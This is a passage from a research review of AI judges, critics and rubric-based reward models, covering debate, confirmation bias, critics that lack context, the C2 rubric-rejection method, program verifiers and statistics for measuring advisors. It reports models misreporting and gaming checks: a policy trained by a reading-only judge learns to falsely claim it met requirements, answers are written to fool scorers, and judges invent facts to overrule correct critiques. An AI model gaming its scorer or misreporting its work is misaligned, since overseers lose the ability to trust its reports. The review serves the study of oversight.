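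In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of all the judges' verdicts that accepted a wrong answer, and the second is the share that rejected a right one.

| Strong model and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 13.3% / 10.8% | 18.3% / 0.8% | 9.2% / 0.0% | 8.3% / 0.0% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | 16.0% / 21.0% | 27.7% / 2.5% | 19.2% / 0.8% | 18.5% / 0.8% |
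| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 17.0% / 4.7% | 16.0% / 3.5% | 7.9% / 3.4% | 8.7% / 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 13.0% / 3.7% | 13.5% / 4.6% | 14.9% / 3.2% | 13.5% / 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 11.3% / 13.8% | 13.3% / 10.3% | 11.1% / 11.4% | 14.9% / 7.5% |

In the first three pairings, moving from consultancy to debate cut false positives by 7 to 10 percentage points, measured as a share of all verdicts, without increasing false negatives. The drop is larger as a share of wrong answers. Opus 4.6 got about 39% of the puzzles wrong, and its judge accepted roughly 70% of those wrong answers in consultancy and 47% in debate.

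Consultancy is a weak baseline, however, because the proposer's argument makes a judge more willing to accept any answer. With a critic's help, the Opus judge accepted slightly more wrong answers than when it saw the answer alone, but it went from rejecting about a third of the right answers to rejecting almost none. For a developer who mainly wants fewer false positives, the critic would have helped in the Gemini pairing and the larger Qwen pairing, but not in the Opus one.

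Wrong labels can also make a critic look harmful. In the team's earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, debate seemed to raise the judge's false-positive rate to 90%, compared with 30% when the judge saw only the answer. The researchers traced the rise to flawed tasks. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks, such as tests that failed correct programs. When the judge rightly accepted one of those programs, its decision was counted as a false positive.

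### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does when the judge sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of accepting them unchecked.

In the table below, the critic's lead is its macro-F1 minus that of the judge alone, calculated from the published error rates. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking, such as tracing the code on an input, when it reached a correct verdict. Claude Opus rated a sample of transcripts for this, and no person checked its ratings.

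| Strong model and judge | Gain from the critic | Critic's lead | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +16 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +12 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +19 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | −6 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +1 | 67% | 53% |

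The first condition fits all five pairings. It also fits the arithmetic of combining two verdicts, since a judge can seldom do much better than follow the more accurate one. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 with the critic was within three points of the critic's own. All the strong models were better at checking answers than at writing them, including the two whose critiques didn't help, so that advantage isn't enough to make a model's critiques useful.

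A further test on the code problems reused the same answers and critiques but replaced the 35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B. The critic's benefit fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The new judge scored much higher in consultancy (0.805 compared with 0.692) but barely higher in debate (0.837 compared with 0.833), because it already had most of the information the critic could provide.

Simpler instructions had a similar effect. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and look for an input that made the program fail, which sometimes led the 35B judge to invent failures in correct programs. In one case, the judge rejected a program for a bug that the preceding line of code prevented, although the proposer and the critic had both assessed it as correct. With the simpler instructions, the judge's macro-F1 in consultancy rose to 0.774, which left the critic a benefit of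 7.3 points. With both the simpler instructions and the larger judge, the benefit was only 1.9 points and could be due to chance.

A developer might therefore get much of the benefit of a critic from a better judge or better instructions. But simpler instructions lowered gpt-oss-20B's macro-F1 under every format, partly because more of its replies were in an unreadable form.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these two conditions from general capability with five pairings, because the three successful pairings were also the most capable. Changing the judge gave evidence against the simplest capability explanation, that critics work better with more capable judges. If that were true, the larger Qwen judge should have gained more from the critiques than the smaller one, but it gained less.

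The evidence for the second condition is weaker. The two judges that checked less also had unhelpful critics, so no pairing shows what happens when a judge trusts a good critic without checking. Such a judge might do well on average, since copying a better critic's verdicts would raise its accuracy to the critic's level. Checking would matter when the critic is wrong, and a judge that checked well could become more accurate than its critic, but none of the three successful judges clearly did.

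Two of the transcripts show good and bad checking. In the first, a program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes, or report that none existed. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program also accepted totals of 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples from the problem statement, found that they worked and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it, tried an input that neither side had used and rejected the program.

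In the second transcript, gpt-oss-120B had written a program that gave the wrong output for an input of zero, and the critic named that input. The judge replied with a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case. The judge had made up this special case, but it overruled the critic and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

### What critics get wrong

Critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers. The Opus critic endorsed about half of the wrong answers, which helps explain why its judge still accepted 47% of them. A critic's agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. On the logic puzzles, critics that endorsed a wrong answer had usually checked it against the proposer's rule when they should have tested the rule itself.

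Invented objections were less common. Critics objected to a right answer in under 2% of all cases on the logic puzzles, but in 3% to 11% on code. The researchers suggest that a false objection is easier to make plausible on code, because a judge that can't run the program may not notice a wrong step in a long trace. One critic traced a correct program, left out a line that updated a counter, and concluded that the program failed. When the proposer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the same faulty trace.

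Further argument didn't correct such errors often enough to matter. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases, and their macro-F1 didn't measurably change. In the smaller Qwen pairing, rebuttals moved 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, again with no overall gain. Adding a second consultant that defended its own answer didn't close the gap with debate either, so the benefit seems to come from the critic's independent check rather than the extra text.

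Rebuttals are also expensive. With the Gemini models, a full debate cost about $0.49 per puzzle, compared with $0.13 for a single critique and verdict. Elasky and colleagues conclude that an answer, one critique and a verdict are enough when the goal is a label. They didn't train any models on the results, so rebuttals could still be useful as training material.

### People who already know the AI's answer

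People who use AI help to check an AI's answer usually know that answer before they begin. This may lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether simple forms of help let people judge an AI that they knew was usually, but not always, right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language, so few participants could answer them unaided. Each person first gave an answer and a probability, then questioned an OpenAI model from 2023 and answered again. The model's answers, collected beforehand, were right on three of the four questions. Before the conversation, half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options, much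 like a one-round debate.

Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from about 56% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference too small to show that reading both helped overall.

The arguments did make people defer less to the model. Someone who started out undecided would have ended up about 74% confident in the model's answer after reading both arguments, compared with 83% without them. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but Kenton and colleagues had seen the same pattern with AI judges. Debate also made those judges less accurate when the model was right, but Recchia's participants showed no such loss.

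Participants who caught the model's mistakes often relied on its inconsistency. In 72 conversations, the person ended up with the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several of its replies. A model that kept making the same mistake would have been harder to catch.

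The second study gave people more time and outside evidence. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They gave a first estimate, read an answer by GPT-4 with its reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using other AI systems. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. GPT-4 also gave half of the participants a list of questions they could research to check its answer.

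The list of questions didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse, at 72% compared with 74%. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer and changed some instructions. The list may have been the problem, because experts thought only about 40% of its questions would lead a layperson's research in a useful direction.

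After doing their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. They think people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, including claims that didn't settle the question. In their Lojban example, someone could confirm the translation of "at the funeral" without learning anything about which of the two options was right.

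The rise in confidence doesn't prove bias by itself. A wrong answer on a difficult legal question may have support in the sources a layperson can find, and an open-minded reader would then become more confident too. Participants also moved less towards GPT-4 when it was wrong, so they learned something from their research. A direct test would have people research the same questions with and without seeing the AI's answer first. Only ten people in the study worked without the AI's answer. They averaged 73% correct, but ten people are too few for a comparison when their scores vary from 50% to 90%.

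### Whether the verdict or the critique comes first

An AI judge can also write its own critique, before or after its verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared the two orders by using the verdicts to train other models. The judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against rubrics. For each criterion, they wrote a critique and then a verdict, a verdict and then a critique, or a verdict alone.

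The researchers trained two small models with each of two judges and tested the trained models on four sets of questions, which gave 16 settings. A separate, stronger model graded the final answers. Training with judges that gave the verdict first produced the best model in 12 of the 16 settings, counting two ties. This order was best or tied for best in all eight settings with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, and in four of eight with the stronger one, GPT-OSS-20B.

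With the weaker judge, the gains from putting the verdict before the critique ranged from substantial to negligible. The trained model's score rose from 0.302 to 0.346 on one set of science questions, but only from 0.260 to 0.261 on a medical set. With the stronger judge, no gain exceeded 0.014, which is no larger than the variation between repeated runs in that setting.

Zhang and colleagues suggest anchoring as one possible explanation. If a weak judge writes an inaccurate critique first, its verdict may follow the critique, just as judges' scores can follow an earlier score in the prompt. A judge that gives its verdict first can't be misled this way. GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it replies, so it may already have settled on a verdict before writing either part, which would explain why the order mattered less for it.

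Anchoring doesn't explain all the results, however. If a bad critique misleads the weaker judge, leaving the critique out should help about as much as moving it to the end. But with that judge, a verdict alone did better than the critique-first order in only four of the eight settings, and worse in three. Being asked for a justification may change the verdict even if the judge writes the justification afterwards. Some of the differences may also be noise.

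Judges that gave the verdict first were also more lenient than those that wrote the critique first. They recognised more of the criteria that an answer met but wrongly marked more of the failed criteria as met. The trained models improved despite these extra false positives, so the effect of a judge's errors on training can be hard to predict from the type of error.

The result also seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that judges check criteria more accurately when they reason before deciding. But the two studies measured different things, since Pan's team tested the verdicts directly and didn't train models on them. Neither study covers critiques from an advisor. A judge that has already given a verdict would probably resist such critiques, whether they were good or bad.

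### Critics without the material they need

Even a capable critic can give harmful advice if it hasn't seen the requirements the answer had to meet. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026) tested this by giving a judge's feedback to the model that wrote the answer and having it revise. The answering model therefore had to decide how much to trust the advice. On two of the three tasks, ordinary software or an answer key scored the revisions, so those scores didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

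The main test used 1,080 answers to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a format. One judge saw only the answer, and another also saw the instruction. For comparison, the researchers told the model only to revise, or gave it an exact list of the requirements it had failed. They repeated the test with factual questions, where the first judge saw the question but not the source text, and with arithmetic problems, where it saw the solution but not the problem. The table shows the share of requirements met or answers correct after one revision.

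| Feedback | Instructions | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the needed material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the needed material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact list of failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instructions, feedback from the judge without the needed material made the answers much worse. With this feedback, the model fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 that the answers had met. When told only to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the model broke the other 146 as a side effect of other changes.

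The answers got worse with each round of such feedback the model followed. On a subset of 300 answers, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round, 71% after two and 68% after three.

A judge that sees only the answer is an extreme case. In a more realistic test, the judge also saw the user's request but not the formatting and length requirements, as if these were in a separate system prompt. Its feedback still reduced the share of requirements met by eight percentage points.

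The other two tasks show that not all of the harm comes from bad feedback. On the factual questions, the judge without the source did about as much harm as a bare request to revise. On arithmetic, the bare request was the most harmful option and led the model to change 69 of 265 correct solutions. The researchers suggest that a model can reread an instruction and find what it missed, but has nothing new to consult once it has finished a calculation. So it may take the request itself as a sign that the solution is wrong.

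The tone of the feedback may matter for the same reason. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) found that a critique in an authoritative tone made GPT-3.5, a much older model, abandon more of its correct answers, with no gain in overall accuracy.

Even a critic that sees the needed material may not help. The judge in the table was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its feedback slightly lowered arithmetic scores even when it could see the problem. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge instead, feedback with the needed material raised scores on all three tasks by 6 to 16 percentage points. Without the material, Haiku's feedback also lowered scores on all three. Having the model act only on the judge's most serious complaint reduced the loss on the instructions task from about 10 percentage points to 4.

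## Training a judge to reject misleading criteria

A judge that follows every rubric does well only if enough of the rubrics are good, and warning the judge in its prompt hasn't solved this. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried many prompts in *Beyond Rubrics*, including one that told the judge the rubric was only an AI-written reference, but bad rubrics still misled it. Kawabata and Sugawara instead trained a judge to decide whether a rubric is worth following, and to judge without it if not. Their method, C2 (for "Cooperative yet Critical"), also trains a second model to write better rubrics.

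### Labelling rubrics by their effect

Training requires examples of good and bad rubrics. C2 finds them without anyone reading the rubrics, by measuring how each one changes a judge's verdict on a preference pair with a known label. The measure is the judge's margin for the correct answer:

margin = ln(probability of the correct verdict) − ln(probability of the wrong verdict)

A positive margin means that the judge favours the better answer, and a margin of 0 means that it is undecided. C2 then processes each pair in five steps:

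1. An untrained model judges the pair without a rubric, which gives the first margin.
2. The same model writes 16 different rubrics for the pair.
3. It judges the pair again with each rubric, which gives 16 more margins.
4. A rubric counts as helpful if its margin is above both 0 and the first margin. It counts as misleading if its margin is below both.
5. C2 keeps the helpful rubric with the highest margin and the misleading one with the lowest.

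Suppose the margin without a rubric is 0.4, so the judge gives the correct answer a probability of about 60%. A rubric that raises the margin to 1.2 (77%) is helpful, and one that lowers it to −0.6 (35%) is misleading. A rubric that lowers the margin to 0.2 (55%) is neither, because it weakens a correct verdict without reversing it.

If the judge starts out wrong, with a margin of −0.4, a rubric counts as helpful only if it reverses the verdict. A rubric that raises the margin only to −0.1 is neither helpful nor misleading, although it moves the judge in the right direction.

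The researchers applied this to 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers with AI-generated ratings. If a pair's 16 rubrics didn't include both one that led the model to the right answer and one that led it to the wrong answer, the researchers sampled again up to five times before dropping the pair. They kept 4,903 pairs for Tulu3-8B and 4,648 for Qwen3-8B, so each model could write both kinds of rubric for nearly every pair.

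### Training the writer and the judge

The rubric writer learns by direct preference optimization, which takes two outputs for the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The helpful rubric is the preferred output and the misleading rubric is the rejected one.

The judge learns by reinforcement learning. It answers each training question eight times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Each pair appears once without a rubric, once with the helpful rubric and once with the misleading one. When there is a rubric, the judge has to reason about it, call it helpful or misleading, and then choose an answer. Its reward is

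reward = 0.6 × verdict + 0.3 × rubric assessment + 0.1 × format

Each term is +1 if the judge gets that part right and −1 otherwise. A judge that gets everything right earns 1. It earns 0.4 if it chooses the right answer but misjudges the rubric, and −0.2 if it assesses the rubric correctly but chooses the wrong answer. For pairs without a rubric, only the verdict and the format count.

When C2 is in use, the correct answer is unknown. The writer produces one rubric, and the judge assesses it and gives a verdict. C2 keeps the verdict if the judge labels the rubric helpful. If the judge labels it misleading, C2 discards the verdict and has the judge decide again without the rubric in its prompt.

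The second call improved accuracy, even though the judge already had instructions in its prompt to replace bad criteria with its own. The improvement was larger when more of the rubrics were bad. Evidently a rubric can still influence a judge that has labelled it misleading, much as people shift their answers towards advice they know is useless.

### Benchmark results

The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks for reward models. The "ordinary judge" had the same kind of training on the same pairs, but without rubrics.

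| Judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no rubric | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| Ordinary judge, no rubric | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| Ordinary judge, self-generated rubrics | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| C2 | 58.3% | 78.5% |

C2 beat the ordinary judge without rubrics by an average of 3.3 points for Tulu3 and 3.8 for Qwen3 across four benchmarks. These averages varied by only about 0.4 points between training runs. Qwen3 improved most on RM-Bench, from 81.3% to 87.8%, and by 2.0 to 3.4 points on the other three benchmarks.

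C2 helped Qwen3 as much as rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B did, but those rubrics helped Tulu3 far more than C2 did. A developer with a weak judge may therefore gain more from using a better model to write the rubrics than from training the judge to reject misleading ones.

C2 also takes more computation than the ordinary judge, because it writes a rubric and sometimes judges twice. On one GPU, Qwen3 took 4.8 seconds per pair with C2 and 2.0 without it. To check whether the extra computation explained the gains, Kawabata and Sugawara ran the ordinary judge 2.5 times for every run of C2 and took the majority verdict. With 4 to 32 runs of C2 per pair, C2 stayed two to three points ahead for Tulu3 and about two points for Qwen3. They made this comparison on only one of the four benchmarks, RewardBench.

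C2's better verdicts also helped to train other models. The researchers had each judge choose between answers to 20,000 prompts, then trained a model on its choices. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chatbot answers that corrects for length, the Tulu3 model won 25.0% of comparisons after training on C2's choices and 19.0% after training on the ordinary judge's. Qwen3 won 40.9% and 38.2%, respectively. GPT-4o, another AI model, decided these comparisons, so they don't show whether people would see the same improvement.

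### When most of the rubrics are bad

Another test varied the share of good rubrics on the 300 hard pairs from the preliminary experiments. GPT-5 had graded these rubrics, so the test used a different definition of a good rubric than C2's training did.

The table shows the results as the share of good rubrics fell from 90% to 10%. The fourth column, calculated from the earlier accuracies, shows how the ordinary judge would do if it followed every good rubric and ignored every bad one.

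| Model | Good rubrics | Ordinary judge | With perfect rejection | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 73% | 73% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 52% | 62% | 70% |
| Tulu3-8B | 90% | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Tulu3-8B | 10% | 39% | 51% | 46% |

For Qwen3, C2 lost only 6 points, while the ordinary judge lost 21. But when 10% of the rubrics were good, C2 scored 8 points more than the ordinary judge could have scored with perfect rejection, so rejection alone can't explain the result. C2's training probably also made Qwen3 a better judge when it has no rubric, or taught it to work out better criteria of its own when given a poor rubric.

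The results for Tulu3 are much weaker. The ordinary Tulu3 judge got 50% of these pairs right without any rubric. C2 scored 51% when nearly all the rubrics were good and 46% when nearly all were bad, so ignoring every rubric would have worked about as well. With 300 pairs, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but C2 fell well short of perfect rejection in both conditions.

When 90% of the rubrics were good, Tulu3's ordinary judge did slightly better than C2. This can happen given the earlier figures for Tulu3, which gained 8.2 points from a good rubric and lost 10.7 from a bad one. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 20% of good rubrics and correctly rejects 70% of bad ones, whatever the pair. If 90% of the rubrics are good, the wrong rejections lose 0.9 × 0.2 × 8.2 = 1.5 points, while the correct ones prevent a loss of only 0.1 × 0.7 × 10.7 = 0.7. If 10% are good, the wrong rejections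 lose 0.2 points and the correct ones prevent a loss of 6.7. The better the advisor, the more accurately a judge must reject advice for the rejections to help overall.

### Which parts of the method matter

C2 changes both the writer and the judge. The researchers' main results and their ablations, which removed one part at a time, together cover all four combinations of changed and unchanged writer and judge. The table shows each combination's average accuracy on three of the benchmarks.

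| Judge | Tulu3, untrained writer | Tulu3, trained writer | Qwen3, untrained writer | Qwen3, trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 58.6% | 62.7% | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| C2's judge | 63.3% | 64.5% | 82.0% | 83.5% |

Replacing the critical judge in the full method with the ordinary one lowered the score by 1.8 points for Tulu3 and 2.3 for Qwen3. Replacing the trained writer with the untrained one lowered it by 1.2 and 1.5. The critical judge therefore mattered somewhat more than the better writer. For Tulu3, their benefits overlapped, since a writer that avoids bad rubrics helps less when the judge can reject them. None of these combinations includes C2's judge without a rubric, so the results can't separate its skill at rejecting bad rubrics from its skill at judging.

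Removing the misleading examples from training lowered accuracy the most. Tulu3's accuracy fell by 3.6 points to 60.9%, slightly below the 61.4% that the ordinary judge achieved without rubrics. Qwen3's accuracy fell by 2.8 points to 80.7%. This ablation changed two things at once: the judge was trained without bad rubrics, and the writer was trained only to imitate good ones.

The result still matters for methods that discard bad rubrics before training. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model two answers and the known preference between them, then asks for criteria that explain the preference. It keeps a rubric only if the same model reaches the known preference when judging with it. The resulting judge did better than others of similar size, but it has no way to reject a rubric while judging. The researchers also warn that rubrics that pass the filter may still carry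 biases from the models and the preference data.

Training a rubric writer and judge together doesn't necessarily solve this either. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes Rubric-ARM, which trains both to maximize correct verdicts but doesn't have the judge assess the rubric. When Yue and colleagues tested the finished system, its judge scored 85.5% on RewardBench without the writer's rubrics and 79.4% with them. On RewardBench 2, the judge also did better without the rubrics, but by only 1.2 points.

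### Limits of learned rejection

Three of the published transcripts show what C2's judge can and can't do. In the first, a user wanted a program that splits text into words at commas and spaces. One criterion was whether the program kept words containing commas intact. The judge identified commas as separators in this task, labelled the rubric misleading and chose the right answer.

In the second example, a user in Scotland asked whether it would be cheaper to heat one room with electricity or the whole house with gas. The rubric asked for a detailed comparison of both methods' costs and efficiencies. Tulu3 rejected the rubric for leaving out efficiency, even though the rubric included it, and chose a one-sentence answer with no cost comparison.

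The third shows that a judge can assess a rubric correctly and still misread the answers. The rubric was good and included a check for an endless loop. The judge called it helpful but then mixed up the two programs and chose the one that never stops.

A more basic problem is that the judge can recognise a misleading rubric only by comparing it with its own idea of a good answer. A judge that doesn't know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin might reject a rubric with a question about bleeding, because the question seems irrelevant, and fall back on its preference for the long answer. It would then be rejecting the advice it most needs, as people do when they discard opinions far from a mistaken first estimate. The same judge might accept a rubric about doses and tablets because that matches what it expects. The writer and judge also start from the same model, so they probably share some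 of these gaps in knowledge.

The training data also has weaknesses. The labels require pairs with known preferences, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from AI ratings. If those ratings favour long answers, C2 will label a rubric that rewards brevity as misleading whenever it leads the judge to the shorter answer. C2 also trains the judge on equal numbers of strongly helpful and strongly misleading rubrics, whereas most self-generated rubrics barely change a verdict. In use, the judge still has to classify these weak rubrics as helpful or misleading.

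A label based on the verdict may also reward a writer for naming the better answer rather than for writing sound criteria. C2's writer sees both answers, and its rubrics include a section of analysis. In one published example, that analysis named the better answer before listing any criteria, and the judge called the rubric helpful and chose that answer. The judge may have learned partly to assess another model's verdict, which is useful but different from recognising sound criteria.

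Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, found that a judge can reach correct verdicts using unsound criteria. They rewarded a rubric writer whenever a judge using its rubric gave the better answer a higher score. The system's average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but the rubrics became less like those of experts. On prompts with explicit instructions, their agreement with expert rubrics (measured by F1) fell from 46.3 to 38.1. The writer replaced requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish with general qualities such as accuracy. It received no reward when two answers tied, and scores for general qualities seldom tie.

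C2's writer drifted towards demanding too much instead, perhaps because extra requirements also help to separate two answers.

Both of C2's judges have eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A stronger judge may be better at spotting bad criteria, as the difference between Qwen3 and Tulu3 suggests. It may also gain less from rubrics, because it makes fewer mistakes that they could correct.

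### Restricting what a rubric can do

C2 lets a rubric contain anything and relies on the judge to catch what is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about images, and they check some criteria with fixed verifiers instead of the judge. Each verifier is a small program that checks one kind of value, such as a time, a formula or a position in an image.

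For each criterion that a program can check, a language model extracts the relevant value from the answer, and the program then compares it with the correct value. The language model isn't given the correct value or the image, so it can't copy the value or work out the answer itself. A judge scores the remaining criteria. In the data used to train and test these models, about 61% of the criteria went to a program.

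The rubric writer can use only the verifiers allowed for the task. If the task is to read text in an image, for example, the writer can use a text comparison but not a position check. It also must not turn a judgment into a yes/no value for a program to confirm. Otherwise the language model would have to judge whether the answer correctly describes, say, a man in a red hat to the left of a bicycle, and the program would only check that the model's output was "yes".

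Yu and colleagues tested the scoring on 1,000 deliberately faulty answers, 250 of each type. The table shows the false positive rate, which here means how often criteria wrongly got credit.

| Type of answer | With verifiers | Without verifiers | With correct values exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Off-topic | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
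| Written to fool the scorer | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

Accuracy on normal answers was about 95% in all three conditions, so a test using only normal answers would have missed the benefit. The differences are modest, but the researchers point out that training can repeatedly reinforce the same exploitable error.

The verifiers didn't remove the problem, because a language model still has to extract the value. An answer written to fool the scorer might describe the right option in vague technical terms without naming it, and the model may then fill in the name. On such answers, the false-positive rate was 21.4% for criteria that a program checked and 13.7% for those that a judge scored. The two groups contain different criteria, so these rates don't show that judges are safer than programs.

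Liu and Wang let the judge write and run its own code. In one of their examples, a user asked for a response that used the letter p at least 15 times. One answer had 16 and the other had 13. Their judge counted with a program and chose correctly in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge had essentially the same criterion but only read the answers, and it chose the wrong one every time.

A judge that only reads can also teach a model to make false claims. When Liu and Wang used Rubric-ARM's judge to train a model, 56 of its 541 test answers explicitly claimed to meet the user's requirements, compared with one before training. The share of answers that met every requirement fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. With the judge that could run code, at most two answers made such a claim, and the share meeting every requirement rose to 76.0%. A claim in the answer can't change the result of a check such as a word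 count, though other differences between the two systems may also have contributed.

Programs can protect a judge from errors in applying criteria, but they don't choose the criteria. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the rubrics can limit their method.

Another option is to write one guide for each domain instead of a new rubric for every question. Yue and colleagues develop the guide using 100 labelled cases from a single domain, such as mathematics or safety. A strong model drafts several procedures, the judge tries each on the labelled cases, and the model adds more specific principles to the best ones. The final guide stays the same for every question in that domain, so a developer can read and test it before the judge relies on it.

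On RewardBench 2, these guides raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 57.0% to 70.5%, while self-generated rubrics lowered it to 50.6%. Some of the gain may come from learning how that benchmark labels its answers, because the 100 cases came from the same source as the test questions. A guide can also reduce accuracy outside its domain. One developed to judge whether answers stay on topic lowered it on factual questions from 52% to about 41%.

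## Measuring an advisor and deciding when to check it

C2 labels a rubric by its effect on verdicts whose correct answer is known, and a developer can measure any advisor the same way. But labels are expensive, and a harmful advisor can easily go unnoticed in a small sample.

### Counting corrected and spoiled verdicts

In the earlier example of harmful advice, the advisor corrected 12 of a judge's 100 verdicts and made 18 correct ones wrong, an apparent loss of six percentage points in accuracy. That estimate rests on only the 30 verdicts that changed. If the advice made no difference to accuracy on average, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 18 would still occur about 36% of the time.

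With b corrected verdicts, c spoiled ones and n cases in all, the uncertainty of the difference is

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In the example, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 17 points to a gain of about 5. The developer can't tell from 100 cases whether the advisor helps or harms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 6 points, the midpoint of that interval, the developer would need about 650 labelled cases.

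Labelling only the pairs on which the advice changes the judge's verdict makes better use of the same budget. When a judge that chooses between two answers changes its verdict, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. Pairs with unchanged verdicts don't contribute to the difference in accuracy. The developer can therefore run the judge with and without the advice on 1,000 unlabelled pairs and label a random 100 of the pairs on which the verdict changed.

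Suppose the verdict changes on 300 pairs, and 40 of the 100 labelled changes are corrections. The estimated effect is 30% × (40% − 60%), again a loss of six points. But the standard error is now only 3.0 points, so the interval runs from a loss of 11.8 points to a loss of 0.2. Measuring the judge's overall accuracy still requires labels on randomly chosen cases.

Some verdicts will change for reasons unrelated to the advice, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Running the judge twice without advice shows how many such changes to expect.

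These measurements also go out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated tests of 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from July 2024 to September 2026. They estimate that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared by the end and another 34% had weakened. The tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged was one of the effects that faded, so the older experiments on deference may overstate the problem in current models. But judges' preference for their own output had grown stronger. A developer should repeat the comparison whenever the judge or the advisor changes.

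### Getting more from a few labels

Suppose a developer has human verdicts on 100 answers and an advisor's verdicts on those and 10,000 more. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines the two sets of verdicts using a method called constrained maximum likelihood. The method is mainly meant to estimate how often a model's answers fail, but it also estimates the error rates of the model checking them, which here is the advisor.

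Let θ be the share of answers that fail, d the share of failures that the advisor flags, and f the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. The share of all answers that it flags is then

q = f + (d − f)·θ

Suppose 20 of the 100 labelled answers fail, and the advisor flags 14 of them and 8 of the 80 good answers. Then d is about 70% and f is about 10%. If the advisor also flags 22% of the unlabelled answers, the equation gives a failure rate of 20%. But 80 good answers are too few to estimate f precisely. With d still at 70%, the failure rate would be 24% if f were 7%, and 13% if f were 15%.

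Maximum likelihood looks for the values of θ, d and f that best explain all the counts at once. It maximises

n₁·ln(θd) + n₂·ln(θ(1 − d)) + n₃·ln((1 − θ)f) + n₄·ln((1 − θ)(1 − f)) + m₁·ln(q) + m₂·ln(1 − q)

The first four counts cover the labelled answers: the failures the advisor flagged, the failures it missed, the good answers it flagged and the good answers it passed (14, 6, 8 and 72 in the example). The last two cover the unlabelled answers it flagged and those it passed.

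When labels are scarce, the best fit can include implausible error rates. Shen and colleagues prevent this by restricting d and f to ranges calculated from the labelled sample. These ranges are 75% credible intervals, which contain the true rate with 75% probability if every rate was equally likely beforehand. In the example, they are about 57–79% for d and 7–15% for f, and they narrow as the developer adds labels.

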